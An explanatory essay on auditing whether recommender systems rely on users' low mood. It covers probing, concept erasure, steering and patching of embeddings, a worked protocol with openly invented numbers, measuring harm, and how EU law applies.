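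The argument from limited space is weaker still for user towers. The penalty there usually applies to the network's weights, not to the vector it produces, so nothing directly removes information that passes through from the input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how much task-irrelevant information training removes. They generated images that varied in shape, texture and colour, with ten options for each, and trained image networks to recognise one of these properties. Linear probes recovered the other two less accurately than from an untrained network but still better than chance, so training had removed only part of the irrelevant information.

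Networks can also lose useful information. When two properties each predicted the right answer perfectly, the networks favoured one, and the other was sometimes harder to recover than before training. A recommender might similarly discard information about low mood if the hour of the night predicts clicks equally well.

Smaller vectors leave less room for information the task doesn't need. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of their network's vectors from 10 to 600 numbers in the test with random *c*'s, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe was worse at finding the *c*'s in smaller vectors. A successful probe on a short vector is therefore better evidence of use than one on a long vector. Resheff and colleagues found a slight trend in the same direction in recommenders. Their classifier identified the gender of film viewers correctly for 77.0 per cent of people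 from vectors of 10 numbers and for 77.8 per cent from vectors of 50. Always guessing "male" would be correct for 71.7 per cent, so even the vectors of 10 numbers held some information about gender.

To test whether the recommender needed that information, the researchers retrained it with a penalty whenever a classifier could predict gender or age from the user vectors. With vectors of 10 numbers, the classifier's accuracy on gender fell to 71.7 per cent, no better than guessing, and they report that the recommender kept most of its performance. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in a music recommender. So good recommendations don't require the vectors to encode gender. The original models may still have relied on it, because a retrained model can learn to do without information the original used.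 The method is also unreliable, since with vectors of 50 numbers and the same penalty, the classifier's accuracy on gender rose to 86 per cent.

In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) looked for a link between how much a user attribute helps a recommender and how well it can be predicted from the recommendations. They trained recommenders with and without users' gender, age, occupation or location, then used a classifier to predict these attributes from each person's top 50 recommendations. The classifier always beat a simple baseline, even when the recommender had not received the attribute as an input. But how well it predicted an attribute had no clear relationship to how much that attribute helped the recommender. Adding gender slightly lowered the recommender's accuracy score on the larger of two film datasets, from 0.074 to 0.073, and raised it on the smaller one,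 from 0.089 to 0.104.

The strength of a signal is an equally poor guide to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one determined by a simple rule and the other by a complicated rule. It learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, and its final step treated both the same way. Yet the answer to the simple question accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last internal layer, and the answer to the complicated one for only about 5 per cent. An auditor therefore can't dismiss low mood just because it accounts for a tiny share of the variation in user embeddings.

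A successful probe should still raise the auditor's estimate of the probability that the recommender uses the state, but how much depends on the system. The evidence is strongest when the vectors are short, training penalised them directly and the loss depended on the order of items. It is much weaker for the output of a large neural encoder, especially if a probe on an untrained copy does nearly as well. In either case, measuring how far the ranking would move without the state requires an experiment that changes the representation.

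## Testing reliance by changing the representation

An auditor with a copy of the ranker can test whether it relies on information about low mood, and no user has to see an altered feed. The test requires editing the mood information in a user's vector, which is hard because no known method is certain to change only that information. Much of the work is therefore finding out what else the edit changed.

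### The experiment, step by step

The auditor first saves a real request from an evening when the user reported low mood, including the user's vector, the candidate videos, the time, the device and every other input to the ranker. The auditor keeps the candidates fixed for now because an edited vector might retrieve different videos, making it impossible to tell whether retrieval or ranking had caused a change.

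Next, the auditor reruns the ranker without editing the vector. If the list differs from the original, the system adds randomness, and the auditor has to fix the random seed or average over many runs. The auditor then edits the vector, runs the ranker again and compares the two lists.

The simplest comparison counts how many of the top 20 videos changed. This misses movement within the top 20, so the auditor should also measure exposure to chosen kinds of content:

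exposure(*c*) = Σᵣ aᵣ · [item at position *r* is of kind *c*] / Σᵣ aᵣ

Here aᵣ is the share of people who reach position *r*, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose everyone reaches the first video in a list of three, 80 per cent reach the second and 60 per cent reach the third. If the only breakup video moves from third place to first, exposure to breakup videos rises from 0.6/2.4, or 25 per cent, to 1/2.4, or 42 per cent, even though the list contains the same three videos. The auditor should choose which kinds of content to measure before the experiment, because out of 200 kinds a few will shift by chance.

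*SteerEval* (2026) suggests a way to check whether an edit does unwanted damage to the ranking. The check measures where the item a user actually chose next ranks among items that are equally relevant to the concept being changed. An edit to mood may move all the breakup videos up or down together, but it should leave the order of the cooking videos mostly unchanged.

Almost any change to a vector replaces a few recommendations, so the auditor also needs to compare the mood edit with edits in other directions. The auditor can repeat the edit with many directions picked uniformly at random, moving each vector the same distance as the mood edit did. This may be too weak a control, because the real embeddings may hardly vary along those directions. For a stricter control, the auditor can shuffle the mood labels, compute a "state direction" from the shuffled labels and scale it to the same length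 as the mood edit.

The other comparison uses a concept that ought to matter, such as a taste for comedy. If editing the comedy direction doesn't change how much comedy appears, the method isn't working, and failing to find an effect of mood isn't evidence that the ranking ignores mood. Popularity is another good choice. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) found a popularity direction inside recommenders that process histories as sequences, and moved each user's activations along it by an amount suited to that user. On several datasets, the recommendations came closer to each user's preference for popular or obscure items without losing much quality.

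### Erasing the state

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the basic experiment for language models. They removed a property from a model's internal vectors and tested whether the model got worse at its task. To remove the property, they used *iterative nullspace projection*. This involves training a linear probe to predict the property, removing the part of every vector that lies along the probe's weights, and repeating both steps on what is left until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

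They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | No edit | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
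| Type of name | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so the model relied on it. The result for grammatical relations, in the first row, is harder to interpret because the method removed 738 directions to erase them, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

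The effect of removing phrase information also depended on whether BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. An auditor should therefore test the ranker on the kinds of request it handles in practice.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It rests on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If all groups have the same average vector, a linear probe gives them the same average score, so it can't do better than giving everyone that score.

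Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

**u**′ = **u** − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (**u** − **μ**)

where **μ** is the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ *whitens* the embedding, so that it varies equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that lies along the state's direction in the whitened space, and Σ^½ returns this part to the original scale before the formula subtracts it. For a single yes-or-no label, this simplifies to

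**u**′ = **u** − [**g** · (**u** − **μ**) / (**g** · **Δ**)] **Δ**,  with **g** = Σ⁻¹**Δ**

where **Δ** is the difference between the average embeddings in and out of the state. The vector **g** points the same way as the weights of the best linear classifier in the brain-recording example of Haufe and colleagues. LEACE therefore uses the probe weights to measure how much of the state a vector contains, and the mean difference to take it out.

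In that example, **Δ** was (3, 0), the probe weights were proportional to (1, 2), and the state raised the score of item P = (1, −0.5) but not of item Q = (0, 1). Take a user at (1.5, 0.2), with **μ** = (0, 0). LEACE moves this user to (−0.4, 0.2). P's score falls from 1.4 to −0.5 and Q's stays at 0.2, so removing the state puts Q ahead. If the auditor instead removed the part of the vector that lies along the probe weights, the user would move to (1.12, −0.56). Q's score would fall to −0.56 and P's would stay at 1.4, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the state affects Q's score and not P's. The group averages would also still differ, so a new probe could still detect the state. According to *MidSteer* (2026), simply deleting a concept direction agrees with LEACE if the vector's entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one.

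Smaller edits give more trustworthy answers. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from a BERT layer, while LEACE removed 17. Iterative projection had its largest effect at layer 6, but LEACE's effect was concentrated at layer 11. In the language model LLaMA 7B, erasing parts of speech at every layer with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method that also equalises the averages raised it to 3.24, so anyone using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

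LEACE protects only against linear probes, and only on the data used to fit it. The auditor should test the erasure on people whose data wasn't used to fit it, and also with a small neural network as the probe, since the ranker is a neural network too. Removing what a neural network can detect is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that doing so often means neutralising a large part of the embedding space, which makes the vectors less useful for everything else.

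### Steering, patching and swapping

Steering adds the state instead of removing it:

**u**′ = **u** + α**Δ**

Setting α = 1 moves the vector by the average gap between a person's bad and good evenings. The auditor can apply this shift to good evenings and check whether the feed becomes more like a bad evening's feed. Trying several strengths, such as −1, 0.5, 1 and 2, shows whether the effect grows steadily. A jump that appears only at α = 8 is weak evidence about real evenings, because it requires a shift eight times the average gap.

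Patching uses two real sessions of the same user. *MechIR* (2025), a software package for applying this method to search engines, works with a baseline run, a perturbed run and a run that combines parts of both. For a recommender, the auditor runs the ranker on a bad evening and on a good one, then runs the bad evening again with the good evening's session embedding. The patched vector is real, but the two evenings differ in more than mood. To transfer only the state, the auditor can replace just that component:

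**u**′ = **u**_bad − [**g** · (**u**_bad − **u**_good) / (**g** · **Δ**)] **Δ**

Swapping in a different user's vector is a blunter test, because it changes everything the vector encodes. It can show whether the ranker uses the vector, but not which information in it matters. *REPREC* (Kavuru, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that recommends products from a user embedding and a written list of the user's recent purchases. The model clearly uses the embedding. When it was given a random other user's embedding, the share of cases in which the right product was in the top ten fell by 11 to 30 per cent across five datasets. For beauty products, the share fell from 0.450 to 0.356, while a version with one learned set of vectors shared by all users scored 0.394, so another user's embedding was worse than a generic one.

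Retraining the recommender without the information is the most demanding test, and it shows whether good recommendations need the information rather than whether the existing ranking relies on it. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* shows how hard it is to judge the effect on accuracy. After the researchers trained gender out of a music recommender, its accuracy score was 0.206, compared with 0.211 for the best ordinary model. But an ordinary model trained for the full number of rounds also scored 0.206, so the loss probably came from the longer training. The removal was also incomplete, as a new classifier could still identify gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.61, down from 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5). *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the method to gender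 and age together, and *LEGO* (2025) also deals with removing several attributes from user embeddings. All three papers concern fixed or slowly changing facts about people, which are easier to label than a mood.

### When steering moved the probe but not the ranking

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) gives the clearest example so far of a ranking that stays the same when the representation changes. In the recommender it studies, one language model summarises a user's past reviews as a short written profile. A second language model predicts the user's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title and description. This design is meant to let users read their profile and correct it to get better recommendations.

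The researchers first changed the text of a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, and had the model rate 330 films and shows from Amazon, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07, about equally in all three genres. Crime titles rose an average of 3.9 places in the ranking of 330, which was not statistically significant. A borderline result with 40 titles per genre disappeared when the researchers increased the number to 110.

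This left open whether the edit had failed to change the model's internal vectors or the changed vectors had failed to affect the ratings. So the researchers steered the vectors directly. They took the average difference between the vectors for crime and romance profiles, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the vectors at the positions of the profile's words. The table gives the results for the sixth block of the network.

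| α | Probe's probability of "crime" | Mean rating, crime | Mean rating, romance | Mean rank, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3.999 | 4.096 | 176.9 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 3.997 | 4.093 | 176.8 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 3.995 | 4.091 | 176.8 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 3.991 | 4.088 | 176.8 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 3.984 | 4.082 | 176.8 |

The probe now classified a romance fan as a crime fan, but the mean rank of crime titles shifted by at most 0.2 places out of 330, at this block and at the two others the researchers tried. The probe's output was partly guaranteed to change, because the researchers had added the difference that the probe measures, so the ranking is the informative result.

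They made several checks before accepting this result. Adding a vector of zeros changed nothing, and neither did adding the same number to every entry, because the network's normalisation removes it. Adding a random direction did change the output, so the intervention could affect the ratings. They also avoided steering the final layer, where the model computes the rating as a weighted sum **w** · **h** of its internal vector **h**. Adding α**d** there changes every rating by the same amount, α(**w** · **d**), so it can't alter the order. They steered blocks 2, 6 and 9 so that the steered profile could still interact with the words describing each item.

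Their explanation is that the model hardly personalised. They had it rate 24 items for each of 25 real profiles. The profile accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings, mostly by determining how high they were overall, and the item accounted for 35.5 per cent. The combination of the two, which is the only part that can reflect personal taste, accounted for 16.1 per cent, and for only 4.1 per cent when the model received titles without descriptions.

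A second test confirmed this. For each of 200 users, the researchers mixed one item the user had chosen with 99 they had never interacted with, and scored each recommender on how highly it ranked the chosen item. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Recommender | Trained to | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular items first | – | 0.697 |
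| Matrix factorisation | predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Written profile and title | predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Written profile, title and description | predict ratings | 0.510 |

Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the training data. Every example was an item that the user had chosen and reviewed, so the data contained no users paired with unsuitable items. The model could predict ratings well by adding a number for the user to a number for the item, without learning which users like which items.

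The study concerned genre in a language-model recommender, not mood, and the steering started from a single profile that the researchers had written. It doesn't suggest that feeds generally ignore such directions, since most also learn from items that people skip. But it does show that an auditor should first test whether the ranking is personalised, by swapping in a stranger's vector. If the swap barely changes the ranking, there is no point testing the effect of mood in that vector.

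### Another path to the same history

A ranker may receive the same behaviour through several inputs. *PinFM* (2025) describes Pinterest rankers that often take a short real-time sequence of the user's actions as well as the output of a large pretrained user model. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) reports that industrial rankers combine the behaviour sequence with other features, and that the network can depend on those features so heavily that the part processing the sequence learns little. Erasing low mood from one vector may therefore leave the ranking unchanged, because the ranker can still infer it from another input.

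If a probe on the ranker's later layers still detects low mood after the edit, the auditor can erase the state at every layer in turn, which *LEACE* calls *concept scrubbing*. The auditor fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited values to the next layer and fits a new eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network can fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

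The auditor can also edit the user's history before it enters any part of the system. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent for language by changing the grammatical gender of a noun in Spanish sentences, along with every word that had to agree with it. They argue that editing the input can guarantee that only one property changes, which editing an internal vector rarely can. An auditor can't edit a mood in a log of clicks, but can delete the repeats of one song, or alter the history as in the tests of autoencoder features, and then rerun the system. This shows which behaviours the ranking relies on, which may be more useful to know than whether it relies on mood.

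### Erasing a taste along with the mood

Suppose the embedding encodes a taste for sad songs but not mood, and people play many sad songs on 30 per cent of low evenings and 20 per cent of others. If **m**₁ is the average embedding on sad-song evenings and **m**₀ the average on the rest, the difference between low evenings and others is

**Δ** = (0.3 − 0.2)(**m**₁ − **m**₀)

This is only a tenth of the gap between the two kinds of evening, but it points in the same direction. Erasure removes a direction completely, however small the difference was, so it would eliminate the whole average difference between sad-song evenings and others. The feed would contain fewer sad songs, and the auditor would wrongly attribute this to mood.

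In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for two associated yes-or-no labels, such as a diagnosis and a treatment. If an eraser equalises the overall average representations of people with and without the second label, it must either destroy the linear signal for the first label or leave the second detectable among people who share the first. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, LEACE left this within-group information in all four image models. They propose removing the average differences within each group that shares the first label. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE.

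An auditor can apply the same remedy by computing the mood difference separately for evenings with many sad songs and evenings with few. If a probe for sad songs does much worse after the edit, that is a sign the remedy is needed. As another check, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT, then gave it back the true labels and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent, but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so that removal had also taken out other information. A company could run this check with the mood labels and a copy of its ranker.

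### Vectors that no real user has

An edited vector may be unlike any the ranker received in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all real vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models, including steering along a mean difference, produced vectors measurably different from natural ones.

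An unusual vector isn't always a problem. If the direction in which it has strayed has no effect on later layers, the output doesn't change. But the vector can also activate parts of the network that stay inactive on real inputs, and these may produce the result the auditor expected. Retrieval by dot product has no such parts, since each score changes in proportion to α, so the danger is greatest in a neural ranker.

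To check whether the edited vectors still resemble real ones, the auditor measures the distance from each to its nearest real vector and compares it with the usual distance between neighbouring real vectors. If the edited vectors are clearly further away, the auditor should use smaller steps. Repeating the test with whole session embeddings from the same person's other evenings also helps, because the system produced those vectors itself.

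### Effects that depend on other components

Patching the session embedding from a good evening into a bad one can give a different answer from patching the other way. Suppose a ranker adds 1 to a breakup video's score if either the session embedding or a separate list of the latest actions carries signs of low mood. If both carry those signs on the bad evening, patching in the good evening's embedding leaves the score unchanged, because the list still triggers the increase. If neither does on the good evening, patching in the bad evening's embedding raises the score by 1.

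| Session embedding from | Latest actions from | Added to score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad evening | Bad evening | 1 |
| Good evening | Bad evening | 1 |
| Bad evening | Good evening | 1 |
| Good evening | Good evening | 0 |

On the bad evening, replacing the session embedding changes nothing, because the latest actions are enough. On the good evening, inserting the bad evening's embedding adds 1. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two tests differ by an *interaction effect*. Writing Y(*s*, *a*) for the score with session embedding *s* and latest actions *a*,

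interaction = Y(bad, bad) − Y(bad, good) − Y(good, bad) + Y(good, good)

which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 here. If the ranker needed both signs before it added anything, the interaction would be +1, and only the test on the bad evening would find an effect.

The difference can be large. One component of the language model GPT-2 had an effect of 2.58 when the researchers inserted its normal output into a corrupted run, but only 0.29 when they corrupted its output in a normal run, because other components compensated. On one task, the two methods' rankings of components by importance had a correlation of only 0.15 in a larger version of the model. On another task, where the inputs differed by a single word, the rankings agreed almost perfectly.

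An auditor should therefore patch in both directions and then patch the two inputs together. The interaction tends to shrink as the two runs become more alike, and it disappears if the later layers are linear between them, so it is best to choose a bad and a good evening with the same hour, device and amount of activity.

### Several retrieval routes

Large systems usually gather candidates by several routes at once, and perhaps only one of them uses a vector that encodes mood. A test that holds the candidates fixed can't detect whether that vector affects which videos are retrieved, so the auditor eventually has to rerun retrieval. Even then, editing one route at a time may show no effect if the others supply the same videos.

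In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine retrieval routes and asked why *Mary Poppins* was missing from one user's top ten. Seven routes had retrieved the film, but the ranker put it 15th. Switching off one route that had not retrieved it made no difference. Switching off three other routes instead also left the film out of the top ten, but switching off all four moved it to sixth. The route that had missed the film had been supporting competing films, but the other routes had masked its influence.

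Across 258,809 cases in which a film or product did or didn't make a list, switching off one control at a time found only 0.4 to 7.5 per cent of the cases where a control was responsible in this sense. The researchers recomputed every later stage after each change, because reusing the old merged list would have tested a system that never runs. Nine routes give 512 combinations of on and off, few enough to test on a sample of requests. Someone auditing for mood can start with two runs, one that edits the state in every route and one that edits it in none, and search the combinations only if the results differ.

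### A worked protocol for low mood

The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor has the same 2,000 volunteers and 60,000 mood reports as in the earlier probing example, but the app now recommends short videos. A fifth of the evenings count as low. A probe on the session embeddings has passed the controls for luck, taste and untrained encoders. The auditor computes **Δ** and **g** from the training evenings and keeps the 4,000 test evenings, about 800 of them low, for the experiment. Before looking at any rankings from the test evenings, the auditor writes down the layer, the edit and the outcome (exposure to sad videos in the top 20).

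The auditor begins by swapping in strangers' session embeddings, which replaces 11 of the top 20 videos on average. The ranking clearly depends on this vector, so it makes sense to continue. To keep each person's lasting tastes, the mood edit uses that person's own average **ū**ₚ in place of **μ**:

**u**′ = **u** − [**g** · (**u** − **ū**ₚ) / (**g** · **Δ**)] **Δ**

Before the edit, sad videos receive 11.0 per cent of exposure on low evenings. With the candidates fixed, the results are as follows.

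| Edit (invented results) | Videos replaced in top 20 | Change in exposure to sad videos, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random directions, same distance | 0.8 | −0.4 to +0.4 for 95% of directions |
| Low mood | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Low mood, within groups with similar viewing | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Taste for comedy | 3.2 | +0.6 |

The comedy edit also lowers exposure to comedy by 7 points, so the method can detect a direction the ranking relies on. The mood edit replaces only slightly more videos than a random edit, but it removes sad videos far more consistently. When the auditor compares evenings with similar viewing, the effect falls from 1.5 points to 0.9, which suggests that the other 0.6 points came from a taste for sad videos. The auditor bootstraps over people and gets an interval of 0.5 to 1.3 points for the 0.9-point effect.

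Steering good evenings along the same matched direction raises exposure to sad videos by 0.6 points at α = 0.5, 1.1 at α = 1 and 2.2 at α = 2. At α = 6 exposure rises by 9 points, but the auditor discards this result because the steered vectors are further from any real vector than real neighbours are from each other. Patching the mood component from a good evening into a bad one lowers exposure by 1.1 points, and the reverse patch raises it by 1.2, so the component's effect depends little on the rest of the embedding. Both effects are slightly larger than the 0.9 points from erasure, as expected, because erasure moves a bad evening to the person's average. That average includes the bad evenings, so erasure covers only four fifths of the gap between bad and good evenings.

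A probe on the ranker's last layer still detects low mood after the edit, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.66 before. The ranker also receives the last 20 actions directly. Erasing the state at every layer increases the effect to 1.6 points, while erasing random directions at every layer has an effect of at most 0.6 points. When the auditor then reruns all the retrieval routes with the edited vectors, the effect grows to 2.0 points.

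The auditor can now report that this version of the app relies on information associated with low mood, and that this raises exposure to sad videos on low evenings from about 9 to 11 per cent. The auditor has to say "associated with" because they matched the evenings on viewing but not on everything else that goes with a bad mood, such as lack of sleep.

If the matched edit had changed exposure by only 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.4, the comedy result would still have shown that the test works. The auditor could then say that any reliance through this direction adds less than half a point of exposure to sad videos. But the ranker might still use mood in a form that a linear edit doesn't reach, or use it to change something the auditor didn't measure, such as how many notifications the app sends.

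## From reliance to harm, and what to do about it

A ranking that relies on low mood may help people, for instance by offering calmer songs or a helpline number, or it may harm them by prolonging a binge. In the invented test of a video app, information associated with low mood raised the share of sad videos shown from about 9 to 11 per cent, or roughly four extra videos in a session of 200. The test can't show whether the extra videos comforted people or made them feel worse.

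### What would show harm

An auditor first has to find out what kind of content gains exposure. "Sad videos" could include a comedian talking about her divorce as well as clips that present self-harm as a relief. The auditor can ask clinicians to rate the videos that moved up and those that moved down, without telling them which are which. Adverts and notifications need the same check, because they can change even if the order of the videos doesn't.

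The next step is to measure whether people end up worse off. Engagement is useless here because a binge raises it. Better measures are hours of sleep, mood the next morning, money lost beyond a limit the person had set, and answers to "Did you stay longer than you meant to?"

The auditor needs a randomised trial to connect such an outcome to the ranking. The app asks volunteers about their mood when they open it, then randomly shows them either the ordinary ranking or one with the mood information erased. It asks first because the ranking might affect the answer. The harm is the difference in the average outcome between the two versions on evenings when volunteers reported low mood.

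To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

independent low evenings. For a small difference of 0.1, that is about 1,570. The 2,000 volunteers in the earlier example report 12,000 low evenings in a month, which is probably enough even though evenings from the same person are not independent.

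A trial is harder to run for acute crisis. If one person in 1,000 has a crisis in a month and the ranking raises that to 1.2 in 1,000, the trial needs about 430,000 people in each group to detect the increase. An ethics board might also refuse to let it run while people were in danger. An auditor will therefore usually have to rely on clinicians' judgement of the content that moved up in the ranking.

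The harm may also come from serving a taste for sad videos, so the trial should include a third version that erases this taste but keeps the mood information. The mood edit should use the direction computed from evenings with similar viewing. Suppose that on low evenings, 40 per cent of people stay up later than they meant to with the ordinary ranking, 36 per cent with mood erased and 39 per cent with the taste erased. Most of the avoidable harm then depends on mood. If the taste edit had reduced late nights as much as the mood edit, the feed would probably be harming cheerful fans of sad videos too, and the company should look at how it serves sad videos to everyone.

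### What EU law covers

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The list does not include mood, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices exclude loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, although temporary unemployment may count. The ban therefore probably does not protect someone whose relationship ended last week.

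The ban still protects some people in a vulnerable state because of their age or disability. It covers children whatever their mood, and one of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so persistent depression could qualify, but a single evening of low mood could not.

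The Commission notes that Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness. This second ban isn't limited to listed groups, but it requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. Neither ban requires intent, but both require significant harm and a plausible causal link to it. A probe can't establish that link, though a randomised trial might. The EU's 2026 addition to Article 5 concerns non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

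An audit can change a company's legal position. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed for reasons outside the system. A company with a working probe would find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee this. The Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias affecting people in a vulnerable social or economic situation as exploitation, but it does if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. Companies therefore have a reason not to test their own systems, which strengthens the case for outside audits.

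Inferring a user's health data can itself break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Health data is a special category under Article 9, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) points out that a company needs one of that article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, even if it only infers the data from engagement. Computing a depression score for an identifiable user very likely requires such an exception, whatever the company does with the score. It is less clear whether health data includes an estimate of one evening's mood, or an embedding that encodes depression before anyone has fitted a probe to it.

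Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions only if they significantly affect a person. The European Data Protection Board (2025) does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender is such a decision, especially if the consequences can be serious. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes in its summary that, for adverts, one factor is whether the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities.

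The Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special-category data. According to the law firm GVZH, this applies even if the company has a valid legal basis for processing the data under the GDPR. The firm gives the example of religious beliefs inferred from location. The ban doesn't cover ordinary posts, so a feed that used inferred depression to rank breakup videos would not violate it. Platforms also may not show profiling-based adverts to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and platforms open to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

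| Rule | What it restricts or requires | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Processing health data, including inferred data, without an exception | Inference |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions that significantly affect someone | Effect |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | Adverts based on profiling with special-category data | Use |
| DSA, Article 28(1) | Safety and privacy measures for minors | Mainly effect |
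| DSA, Article 28(2) | Profiling-based adverts to known minors | Use |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Use and effect |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation | Use and effect |

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026 and not yet law, would come closer to covering the 3 a.m. case. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the draft's definition of a vulnerable consumer includes people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement, which might include a recent breakup. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the draft also explicitly treats continuing to use a service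 as a transactional decision. A service that prolongs a binge could therefore count as distorting a consumer's choice even if the person buys nothing.

The proposal would also extend the DSA's two advertising bans to traders that aren't online platforms. But it leaves out a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Inside Privacy describes earlier proposals to blacklist practices that exploit emotional distress, exhaustion or grief, which would have covered low mood more directly.

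### Removing the information

A company that finds harm can erase the state from the vectors each time the ranker runs. It fits the eraser on data from volunteers who reported their moods, then applies it to all users, who don't have to report theirs. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) propose a similar procedure for models that make predictions from tables of data. They use patching to find the layers through which a sensitive attribute affects a prediction, then steer those layers to reduce the effect. They warn that the direction they edit may also carry unrelated information.

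The best case for removal is that a ranker can't exploit information it doesn't have, whatever its engineers later ask it to maximise. Removing the information during training also protects the stored embeddings. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, do this by adding a term to the recommender's loss:

L = L_rec + η Σᵢ W(Pᵢ, P*)²

L_rec is the ordinary recommendation loss, Pᵢ is the cloud of embeddings for group *i* (such as women), P* is a target cloud shared by all groups, and η sets the weight of the defence. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud have to move to form the other. Training starts as usual, then the method computes P* between the groups' clouds and pulls each of them towards it. P* has to stay spread out, because squeezing all users together would also erase their tastes. If the clouds match completely, even a nonlinear classifier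 can't tell the groups apart.

The researchers tested three recommenders on four datasets of films, music and short videos. The attacker was a small neural network that tried to infer gender, age group or an anonymised user category from the embeddings. Without a defence, the attacker's balanced accuracy averaged 0.53 across attributes with different numbers of categories. The table gives average relative reductions and uses NDCG to measure ranking accuracy.

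| Defence | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added after training | −19% | −59% |
| Groups pulled together after training | −22% | −9% |
| Adversarial training | −13% | −15% |
| RAID | −29% | −6% |

Adversarial training, which penalises the recommender when a classifier can infer a user attribute such as gender, was unstable. On one music dataset, it raised an attacker's balanced accuracy at inferring gender from 0.72 to 0.98. Resheff and colleagues had seen a similar failure in their film recommender.

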